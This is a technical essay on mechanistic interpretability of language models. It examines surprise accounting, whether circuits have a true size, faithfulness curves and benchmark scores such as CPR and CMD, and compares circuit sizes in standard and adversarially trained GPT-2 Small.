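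Neither pattern is much use by itself. By the same method, pointing out the AND and OR gates without the NOT gates would raise the total from 107.25 to 114.25 bits, because it would add seven bits without revealing any correlation between the halves. Once the NOT gates have been pointed out, taking the fourth step layer by layer from the inputs lowers the total by increasing amounts, to 96.69, then 71.32, then 23 bits. The last layer has only one pair of gates, and checking it adds one bit and removes 49. The proof that every size on a smooth frontier is best at some exchange rate assumed diminishing returns, but this example has increasing returns.

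### When to stop looking

Minimising total surprise picks the 23-bit explanation once someone has found it, but someone who has only the 107.17-bit explanation can't tell from its total that a much better one exists. To judge whether to expect a better explanation, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect one.

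In the example, ARC knew the amount because it had built the circuit. It chose the gates in one half at random, copied and negated that half, and joined the two with an OR gate. This fixed 23 otherwise random choices, so a random circuit with the same wiring would show the full pattern about once in 8.4 million (2²³) tries. The 23-bit explanation accounts for the whole pattern. An explanation at 107 bits would have left 84 bits to look for.

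A long explanation can also be good enough by this criterion. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table may have the lowest total surprise of any explanation, even if it barely simplifies the network.

For a trained network, the optimisation comes from training, and nobody has a direct count of it. The number of bits in the weights gives an upper limit. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, includes a ten-parameter model that reads two numbers and reports the position of the smaller. It makes an error about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation costs about 40 bits:

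- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input space
- 22 bits for finding that the two coefficients agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in each of two other regions

The explanation predicts the error rate nearly exactly, so almost no surprise remains. ARC considers this a full understanding because it thinks training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. That judgement is plausible but isn't based on a measurement. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights take up 320 bits, so the upper limit alone would not show that 40 is the lowest possible total.

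ARC thinks it more or less fully understands a 32-parameter model that takes three numbers as input, but not a 432-parameter model that takes ten. The second model is right 95.3% of the time, and the researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons compute. They then used the same idea to build by hand a larger network that reached 99%. This did not fully explain the trained model, because they could not match most of its neurons to those of their own network or derive an adequate estimate of its accuracy.

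Applying the criterion to a circuit in GPT-2 Small would be much harder. Surprise accounting requires an estimate of the model's performance derived from the explanation, whereas a faithfulness score is a measurement. The upper limit on optimisation would also be very loose, at about four billion bits for 124 million parameters. Most of that optimisation went into predicting text in general, and researchers studying IOI would need to know how much of it produced that one behaviour. ARC's small models avoid this problem because each does only one task.

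ARC also expects that researchers will have to build the explanation during training, to account for how optimisation shaped the model, whereas a circuit study normally starts from the finished weights. In a 2026 overview of the agenda, an ARC researcher gives another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no practical analysis could recover the structure from them.

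### The reference class

The bit counts depend on which alternatives are considered possible. Noticing the OR gate adds one bit because ARC assumes that each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. If XOR and its negation were also possible, and all four were equally likely, each gate would add two bits and the full explanation would total 31 bits instead of 23. The stopping criterion would still work in this example, since the construction would also have involved 31 bits of choices. But a trained network has no given list of alternative networks, and different lists can give different totals.

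A reader raised this objection in the comments on the 2024 post. The author agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary and called it an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. The author added that a paper then in preparation would explore the problem but had not resolved it.

Later that year, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* that a method for making such guesses should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, its estimate for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 should be 20 × 4.5 = 90 before any digits are computed. If the first digit turns out to be 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5, but the method should have no way to predict the direction of that change beforehand.

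One way to make this precise is to require that the guesses have zero average error over a distribution of problems. This makes them testable, but somebody still has to choose the distribution, which is much the same problem as choosing a reference class. The calculation can also be intractable. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for one of their two test problems, computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

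### Explaining a given model

Another commenter asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length. The author replied that description length selects a model for some data, while surprise accounting explains why a given model behaves as it does. For the logic circuit, the data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE. The shortest description is a circuit that always outputs TRUE. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why these 15 gates produce it.

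The same distinction applies to language models. The rule "output the name that occurs only once" solves IOI and takes very few bits to state, but it includes no component of GPT-2 Small. The rule could rank above any circuit on a score that compares only outputs, but not under surprise accounting, because it does not make the behaviour of GPT-2 Small's particular weights less surprising.

### ARC's work since 2024

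ARC has since moved to a different test, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The goal is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same computing time. The estimate must come from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC conjectures that every network has a suitable explanation, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

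In an early version, the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Circuit studies have a similar loophole when they test a circuit with a single score on a single task.

The principle lets an explanation's length grow in proportion to the number of parameters. ARC expects an algorithm to use these explanations to make estimates. It does not expect people to read them, and accepts that they may be as incomprehensible as the network itself. The work therefore offers little help to someone who wants a circuit of a few hundred edges to study, since ARC no longer aims to keep explanations short for human readers.

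In *AlgZoo*, ARC still uses surprise accounting to define full understanding, but focuses less on achieving that than on matching sampling. The 2026 overview does not mention surprise accounting. It suggests describing a network's structure through forms of compression related to Kolmogorov complexity, and says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

The approach also assumes that good explanations exist and that researchers can feasibly find them. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than producing the phenomenon.

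## Whether a circuit has a true size

Each rule for choosing a circuit size requires the researcher to choose a number, such as a threshold, a budget or a penalty per edge. If the model had a boundary between the edges that produce a behaviour and the rest, the best rule would be the one that found it, and nobody would have to defend their choice of number. Researchers hold three views on whether such a boundary exists.

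On the definite-circuit view, a circuit has a real boundary, and the smooth curve is an artefact of measurement. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue against this view in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, but find it assumed throughout the field. For example, Wang and colleagues looked for the subgraph "responsible for completing the task", and some benchmarks score a method by whether it recovers one correct circuit. Rai and colleagues defend a modified version, in which the boundary comes from the model's own computation and need not match a human-defined task. The definite-circuit view has some support, because some networks do have such a boundary. Shi and colleagues found that hard-coded circuits passed strict tests that most discovered circuits failed. A trained model could have an equally sharp boundary that looks blurred because the edge ranking is poor, or because researchers average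 over prompts that use different circuits.

On the graded view, edges contribute to varying degrees, and any cutoff between the circuit and the rest of the model is arbitrary. There is some reason to expect graded contributions, since training favours whatever lowers the loss and rarely pushes a small contribution to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they describe behaviour as the product of many competing, partly redundant mechanisms.

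On the purpose view, the right size depends on what someone wants the explanation for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a pragmatic position of this kind, in which an explanation only has to help people predict the model, control it or make decisions. Gauderis and colleagues also let the user choose the faithfulness threshold.

### Why a smooth curve proves little

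A smooth faithfulness curve looks like evidence for the graded view, but averaging can produce one from abrupt steps. Suppose that each prompt *i* has a faithfulness of 0 until the circuit reaches some size sᵢ, and 1 from there on. If all *n* prompts count equally, the average is

$$F(k) = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } s_i \le k}{n}$$

This is the cumulative distribution of the sizes at which prompts are solved. Four equal groups of prompts with different sizes give the following values:

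| Edges kept | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

With more groups of prompts, the steps in the average curve would blend into a smooth rise, even though no single prompt's curve is smooth. The averages would be the same if every prompt had a faithfulness of 0.25 at 100 edges, 0.50 at 300 and so on, so we cannot tell from the average curve which case holds.

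The spread between prompts can distinguish a circuit that solves half the prompts from one that half solves every prompt. At 300 edges, the standard deviation would be 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread in the scores of the IOI circuit, but they measured one circuit, and a spread at one size doesn't show whether each prompt's curve has a step. To find out, a researcher would have to plot separate curves for individual prompts, using the logit difference rather than accuracy, which is always 0 or 1 on a single prompt.

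Steps would only partly support the definite-circuit view, because they would give a size for each group of prompts but not for the task as a whole. In the example, an 85% threshold selects 3,000 edges and a 75% threshold selects 1,000, but neither number describes how the model handles group A. The position of each step would also depend on the edge ranking. If the four groups use separate circuits and the ranking lists them one after another, group D's step comes at 3,000 edges even though the group needs only the last 2,000 of them.

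### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to one prompt and found that ordinary methods did badly. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, keeping the 1,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest on a single prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's score on that prompt. A 1,000-edge circuit ranked on the whole data set recovered about 65% of the model's score on the data set. They attributed the difference to noisy gradients, which averaging over many prompts smooths out, and to effects that depend on combinations of edges.

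They also found the usual faithfulness score unstable on single exam questions. As the circuits grew, it swung above 1 and below 0 instead of stepping up cleanly or rising gradually. One cause is a small denominator, which is the difference between the model's scores on the original and counterfactual prompts. On one question these scores were −0.04 and −0.16, so a circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of 2.15. Their replacement measure subtracts a penalty for any deviation from the model's score, in either direction, and has a minimum of 0, which is the value it gives that circuit.

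Their search method rewrites the question nine times, ranks the edges on each version, builds ten circuits of the same size and keeps the one that is most faithful on the original question. They tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, averaged 0.6 on the new measure. The ordinary ranking needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Earlier methods therefore needed large circuits mostly because they searched poorly, as the definite-circuit view would predict.

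Some of the fortyfold reduction may be luck, since the method picks the best of ten circuits by its score on one prompt and reports that same score. Wu and Barez offer some evidence that the selected circuits are not better only by luck. For one IOI prompt, they found that 500-edge circuits from the prompt, its variants and the whole data set all shared 66 edges. But the rejected circuits also contain those edges, so the overlap cannot explain why one circuit is better than another. A more convincing test used 32 prompts where GPT-2 Small showed strong gender bias. Switching off the gender-related features found in the most faithful of ten circuits reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for features from the least faithful circuit.

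### Groups of prompts

If the definite-circuit view is right about groups of prompts, researchers should be able to find the groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. Its method, ACC++, starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and identifies the signals that make each one attend to a particular token. It removes the head's incoming signals, largest first, until its attention to that token falls below a cutoff, then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals.

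In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. The same late head copied the name to the output in both cases but received different signals. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that an automated system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the signals were more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that depended on the wording of the prompt instead of the order of the names.

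An IOI curve for GPT-2 Small therefore averages over at least two groups of prompts that the model handles somewhat differently. The size of each group's circuit is still unsettled. ACC++ circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small average 154 edges, while those from the method's predecessor averaged 639. In Gemma-2 2B, the average fell from 7,086 to 215. Franco and colleagues regard most of the removed parts as spurious, and ACC++ does measure attention more accurately. But its cutoff also comes from a rule of thumb, and they leave a principled choice of cutoff to later work.

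Rai and colleagues tested for groups by checking whether circuits transfer. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three, and found a circuit for each variant. They then paired variants of the same task and ran each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. A circuit failed if it was less faithful on those prompts than the other variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

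Of 136 pairs of task variants across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one of the largest losses, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for recalling the contents of the first box in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on questions about the eighth box. One-way transfer could mean that one variant's mechanism contains the other's, or that the two overlap. Nested mechanisms would produce steps like those in the table, with some prompts solved well before others.

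They also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering prompts according to which edges had high scores. For the seven pairs that did not transfer at all, clustering largely separated the two variants. For the rest, it produced no clearer differences between circuits than splitting the prompts at random. The researchers had to set the number of clusters themselves because a statistical criterion split the data too finely. A researcher who divides a task into groups so that each has a definite circuit must therefore choose how many groups to allow, up to one per prompt.

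### Many circuits for one behaviour

The definite-circuit view faces a different problem if several circuits explain the same behaviour on the same prompts. Méloux and colleagues examined this in networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

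Each of these circuits also had many interpretations, which are ways of describing every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that are consistent with its activity. The circuits averaged about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 in a network with six hidden neurons. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

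Not all 85 circuits are serious rivals, because a circuit with useless parts still counts if its answers are right. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove many of these, but Méloux and colleagues report that this preference could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

A model can have a true circuit size without having a unique circuit. If ten different circuits tied for the smallest that reaches a given level of faithfulness under a given type of ablation, their common size would still be a fact about the model. Evidence that circuits differ in structure is therefore evidence against a single true circuit, but it is evidence against a true size only if it also shows that there is no stable minimum.

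Chen and colleagues trained masks to find an accurate IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. One pair had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both circuits gave the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected by chance. In 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

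These 11 edges gave the right name on more than 90% of prompts when run alone. Chen and colleagues searched among them and found a circuit of three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. The similar sizes of the larger circuits are therefore little evidence of a true minimum. They reflect the weight of the sparsity penalty, and a modest cut in the required accuracy allows a circuit hundreds of times smaller.

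The three-edge circuit may also work in a way that the full model does not. It runs from the input through the first MLP and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as one of two that lower the correct name's score. The circuit has no edge into the head's query or key, so the head attends equally to every token. If it lowers a name's score each time the name occurs, the name that occurs twice will fall further, and the other name will score higher. In the full model, the head receives query and key inputs that direct its attention, so this counting mechanism would be a product of the ablation.

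The training objective also affects how much the circuits differ. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from several random starting points. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to give the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's full predictions. A stricter definition of the behaviour thus removed some of the alternatives, though far from all of them.

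Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why alternative circuits exist. If the effects of edges on the output roughly add up, each circuit corresponds to a sum of many small contributions. There are so many possible circuits that some very different sets of edges must have almost the same sum. When the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin, small differences between the sums do not change the answer. This makes it plausible that any large model contains many faithful subgraphs, but it does not show that the model uses each of them, since a set of edges can add up to the right total by coincidence.

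### Backup components

Some alternatives exist because models have backup components, which act only when others fail. Wang and colleagues included backup heads in their IOI circuit, and later researchers found similar behaviour elsewhere and called it the hydra effect. A backup head can respond to a failure because it reads the residual stream, which changes when an earlier head's output is missing.

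Backup heads can affect circuit size. In an invented example, a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2.8 if the main head is removed but nothing otherwise.

| Heads left in place | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Main head only | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| Backup head only | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.00 |

A circuit with only the backup head passes a 90% threshold, although that head does nothing in a normal run. But the example has no gradual boundary. The circuit has one head if we count the heads that produce the behaviour in normal use, and two if we count the heads that would have to fail before it disappeared.

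Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits differ from backups because they are already active when the model runs normally. But their results make it hard to see the two large circuits as independent mechanisms. When they deleted every edge of the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. This removed only 96 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and the second circuit had a perfect score when run alone. The second circuit therefore cannot take over by itself when the first is deleted, either because the 96 shared edges are essential or because some of the thousands of other edges prevent it from working.

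They also tested whether any edge was indispensable. Deleting one edge of the three-edge circuit from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while deleting any two lowered it to about 31%. When they barred all three edges from the search, it found no accurate circuit for IOI as a whole, but it did find accurate circuits after they split the prompts by the order of the names. These circuits are weaker evidence against an essential core than they first appear, because the split makes the task much easier. The right answer is then always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

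### The shared core as a candidate

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best candidate for a true circuit. They ran ACDC on the copying task three times in each of their five token-frequency conditions for each of the five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Repeated runs in the same condition often selected different edges, and in the largest model only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three runs. The circuits were still interchangeable, since a circuit's accuracy on the prompts from another run was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

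They then kept only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Edges that appeared in only one condition had an accuracy of zero on their own, and 1–2% of them appeared in all three runs. The edges common to all five conditions included a large share of the heads known to copy tokens, such as those that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

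A control experiment suggests that the researchers would have noticed if the conditions had used different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In the six models that used separate components for the two rules, circuits for the same rule overlapped by an average of 79%, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

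The core is therefore good evidence that a stable mechanism exists, but it does not give a true size. Its size depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in. If edges must appear in all five instead of three, the core recovers only 67% of the circuits' accuracy in Pythia-160m and 14% in Pythia-1.4b. Its size also depends on the ACDC threshold τ. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the cores had 28 to 367 edges, depending on the model, and the circuits averaged 30 to 386. Cores so close in size to their circuits would probably grow or shrink with them if τ changed.

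Voting can also make an arbitrary choice look stable. Suppose a model has two interchangeable routes and each run of ACDC keeps one at random. In five circuits, one of the two must appear at least three times, so the core will always contain a working route, but chance decides which one. With three such routes, there is a 37% chance that none appears three times, and the core then contains no route at all. The high performance of the real cores suggests that this rarely happens on the copying task. It does not rule out an arbitrary choice between working routes, and Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways.

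### Sparser models and sharper units

The boundary may also look blurred because heads and MLP layers are the wrong units. A single head can do several jobs, so an edge between two heads may carry signals for many behaviours and contribute a little to each. In 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to avoid this by training transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights differ from zero, so that each unit has few connections and a researcher can follow most of them. They then pruned the models to find a circuit for each of several simple tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than ordinary ones with the same task loss, which measures how badly a circuit predicts the right token, and people could work out what the parts did.

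A replication with three tasks broadly confirmed the difference in size. Sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing a pronoun to match a name and for a simplified version of IOI, but only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits for deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. About 10 nodes were enough for a loss below 0.05 on the pronoun task.

The same replication gives reasons to doubt that these circuits show what the model does. In one test, the researcher pruned the model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. Pruning can therefore build a behaviour out of a model's parts as well as find one already there. In the pruned pronoun circuit, the only attention head attended equally to all tokens, while in the original model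 it attended strongly to the name. Some nodes also responded to different things before and after pruning.

Another test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the gender of the first. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second name's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a loss below 0.15. When both names had the same gender, many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average. These failing circuits were small and readable, but they used a shortcut that the full model does not rely on.

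Circuit size depended heavily on the test even in these models. Replacing excluded nodes with averages instead of zeros enlarged the pronoun circuit from about 10 nodes to about 100. Transformers also rescale their activity at each layer, which can amplify a weak signal in a small circuit. Fixing the scale at its value in the original model made the circuits much larger at the same loss. One proposed remedy is to ablate random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the excluded nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on removing exactly the right ones. Sparse models may have sharper boundaries than ordinary ones, but the sizes measured so far don't establish where those boundaries are.

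### How much detail an explanation needs

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about whether more detail improves an explanation. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that more detail improves an explanation of a mechanism if the detail is relevant. Relevance depends on a contrast, such as why one thing happened rather than another. Michael Strevens emphasizes abstraction more in *Depth* (2008). On his account, a good explanation leaves out whatever makes no difference to the fact being explained, and including it makes the explanation worse.

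On both accounts, we must say what needs explaining before we can decide which details to include. For circuits, this favours the purpose view, and Elimadi's IOI curve for the standard model shows how much the choice of what to explain can matter. On that curve, the logit difference is positive when F is above 0.5.

- **Why does the model favour "Mary" rather than "John"?** The 256-edge circuit still favours the wrong name on average, while the 512-edge circuit, with an F of 0.73, favours the right one. A few hundred edges are enough.
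- **Why does it favour "Mary" by about 3.5 logits rather than 3?** An answer accurate to within 5% of the logit difference needs an F of about 0.975. The smallest tested circuit to reach this has 16,000 edges.

An edge that changes the logit difference by 1% is irrelevant to the first question and may be relevant to the second. Strevens, Craver and Kaplan would all leave it out of an answer to the first. They disagree more about an edge that is relevant but makes only a small difference. Craver and Kaplan would count its absence as a gap in the explanation, even if a shorter account is easier to use. Strevens would let a researcher ask a less precise question instead, and would not consider the shorter answer incomplete.

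On the purpose view, once someone has fixed the question, the prompts, the ablation and the tolerance, the smallest circuit that qualifies has a definite size, even if nobody can find it. Practical aims can sometimes supply the tolerance. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour can ablate edges until it stops, which in the animacy study took about 20 edges, far fewer than most of its models needed to perform the task. The view helps a researcher much less if they only want to understand how the model does something, because that aim doesn't specify how accurate the explanation has to be.

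## Reporting the curve and checking a finding along it

A researcher with no reason to prefer an 85% threshold to a 90% one can report results at both. More generally, they can publish the whole faithfulness curve and check whether their conclusion holds at several circuit sizes. This works well for comparisons, such as the claim that one model needs fewer edges than another, but a researcher who wants to describe what each edge does still needs a definite list of edges.

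### Two scores for a whole curve

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues scores discovery methods on the whole curve. Because most methods don't set a cutoff, it combines results from ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges). Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, note that this gives a fuller picture of a method than any one cutoff would.

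The first score, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Let Fⱼ be the faithfulness at the *j*th size, and let wⱼ be the distance from that size to the next, as a share of all edges. The formulas in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) then amount to

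$$\text{CPR} = \sum_{j=1}^{9} \frac{w_j}{2}\,(F_j+F_{j+1})$$

$$\text{CMD} = \sum_{j=1}^{9} \frac{w_j}{2}\,(D_j+D_{j+1}), \quad \text{where } D_j = |1-F_j|$$

The sum uses the trapezoid rule, so each term is the width of an interval times the average height of the curve at its two ends. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of 0.999. The CPR is 0.001 short of 1 because the sum leaves out the interval below the smallest size.

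A higher CPR is better, with no upper limit, while the best possible CMD is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour. The benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so a method's CPR and CMD usually describe different curves.

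### Scores above a perfect match

The highest CPR scores come from circuits that outperform the model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIM, a method that corrects gradients for parts of the model that compensate for one another. For example, a head may divide its attention between two positions that carry the same information. Lowering one position's attention score shifts attention to the other and barely changes the output, so the gradient is close to zero for both. GIM calculates the gradient as if the head spread its attention more evenly.

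The table gives CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small and, where available, the average over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling (learned masks) | 0.97 | – |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.56 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.23 | – |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| Activation patching | 2.30 | – |

A perfect match with the model would rank below EAP in the first column. Uniform Gradient Sampling, which learns masks that preserve the model's behaviour, scores close to a perfect match and comes second to last. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, GIM scored 3.54, so its circuits averaged about three and a half times the full model's faithfulness.

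On CMD, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, a distinction that affects a ranking by signed score but not one by absolute score.

In recent results on the benchmark, the leading method also sometimes depends on the score. Mondorf and colleagues' hybrid ensemble, which combines several attribution methods with edge pruning, led the competition's leaderboard on both CMD and CPR. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports only CMD for its attribution method, RelP, which came first on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and second on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two newer methods, Matryoshka Attribution and its own JuntaLearner, on circuits made of whole components. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, while Matryoshka Attribution did better on CPR, mostly because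 its faithfulness rose above 1. CMD therefore deserves more weight than CPR when the goal is to explain a model.

### Where the weight falls

Summarizing the curve as an area removes the need to choose one size, but it gives some sizes more weight than others. The benchmark measures size on a linear axis, so the interval from 50% to 100% of the edges makes up half the axis. Under the trapezoid rule, the circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight and the circuit with 20% gets another 20%. The full model gets 25%, although its faithfulness is 1 by definition. The five sizes from 0.1% to 2%, which include most circuits that a person could study, get 3.4% in total.

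The random rankings in Edin and colleagues' comparison show the effect. If a random circuit recovers nothing with half the edges or fewer, and the full model recovers everything, the last interval adds 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25 to the score. The random rankings scored exactly 0.25 in four of the 11 combinations, solely because the curve includes the full model.

The small circuits barely affect CMD either. Suppose a ranking recovered nothing with 2% of the edges or fewer (up to 650 edges in GPT-2 Small) and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be 0.034. The standard EAP-IG circuits that Nikankin and colleagues tried to improve scored worse, with a CMD of 0.041 for IOI in that model.

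### One curve, two axes, two winners

Plotting size on a logarithmic axis gives small circuits much more weight in the area under the curve. Elimadi did this when comparing the standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small on IOI, and reported areas under F(k) against the natural logarithm of *k* of 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one. A faithfulness of 1 at every size would give an area of about 10.4. If the same measurements are plotted on a linear axis, the trapezoid rule gives the robust model the larger area.

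| Axis | Standard | Robust | Share of axis up to 512 edges | Share above 16,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.87 | 0.60 | 60% | 7% |
| Linear, as a share of the maximum | 0.944 | 0.964 | 2% | 51% |

The standard model leads on the logarithmic axis only because of circuits with fewer than 512 edges, which nobody would report because their faithfulness is too low. In that range, both models' faithfulness is negative for much of the range and never reaches 0.73. The result also depends on the smallest size included. The standard model still leads, by 4.27 to 4.18, if the logarithmic plot starts at 128 edges, but the robust model leads by 4.14 to 4.11 if it starts at 256.

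When two curves cross, which one has the larger area depends on how the sizes are weighted, and no choice of axis avoids this. Either curve can have the larger area if the sizes where it is higher get enough weight. If one curve is higher at every size, it has the larger area under any weighting, so a reader can rank the two without an area. An area is therefore most useful for condensing many comparisons into one table, as in a benchmark, and least useful for comparing two models whose curves are both available.

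The area also depends on how the researcher selects edges. Keeping the circuits connected raised Elimadi's IOI area by 0.81, three times the gap between the two models. Elimadi uses the area to describe how well partial subgraphs recover the behaviour, and bases the claim about circuit size on faithfulness thresholds.

### Comparing two models at every threshold

Elimadi compared two models to test whether a model with tidier internal representations also has smaller circuits. Both started from the same GPT-2 Small checkpoint and trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. One of them, the robust model, also trained on token vectors that a ten-step attack had shifted slightly to make its predictions worse. Both models still favoured the right name on more than 99% of 1,000 IOI prompts, so a difference in circuit size would not simply reflect a difference in ability.

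The robust model's representations were tidier by two measures. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activity with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features were active on the IOI prompts. Whether its circuit was smaller depended on the faithfulness threshold. Elimadi compared the models at thresholds of 70%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The next table extends the comparison to every whole-number threshold from 62% to 99%, using the first tested circuit size on the published curve that reaches each one.

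| Faithfulness threshold | Standard | Robust | Smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62–73% | 512 | 1,000 | standard |
| 74–87% | 1,000 | 1,000 | neither |
| 88–89% | 2,000 | 1,000 | robust |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | robust |
| 91% | 8,000 | 1,000 | robust |
| 92–97% | 16,000 | 2,000 | robust |
| 98% | 16,000 | 8,000 | robust |
| 99% | 32,491 | 16,000 | robust |

Researchers who each applied a single threshold correctly to the same data would reach different conclusions if their thresholds differed. One using 70% would conclude that tidier representations come with larger circuits. Another using 85% would find no difference, and a third using 90% would find that the robust model needs a quarter as many edges.

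The full table supports the more careful claim that the robust model needs fewer edges at every threshold from 88% upwards. The size of the advantage is much less certain. It ranges from twofold to eightfold, and over much of the range where it is eightfold, it drops to twofold if we use the size after which faithfulness stays above the threshold instead of the size at which it first crosses. The ratio is especially sensitive to small errors because the standard model's faithfulness has a long plateau. It is 0.89 at 2,000 edges, so an error of 0.01 could turn the fourfold difference at 90% into a twofold one.

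The standard model's advantage at low thresholds is weaker. Linear interpolation puts the 70% crossings at about 490 edges for the standard model and 660 for the robust one, a much smaller difference than that between 512 and 1,000. The advantage also did not replicate. Elimadi trained five more robust models with different strengths of adversarial training, and one of them reached 70% at 512 edges, like the standard model. When Elimadi repeated the experiment on another collection of web text, the order at 70% reversed: the robust model needed 512 edges and the standard one 1,000. But at 90%, every robust model needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges, while both standard models needed 4,000.

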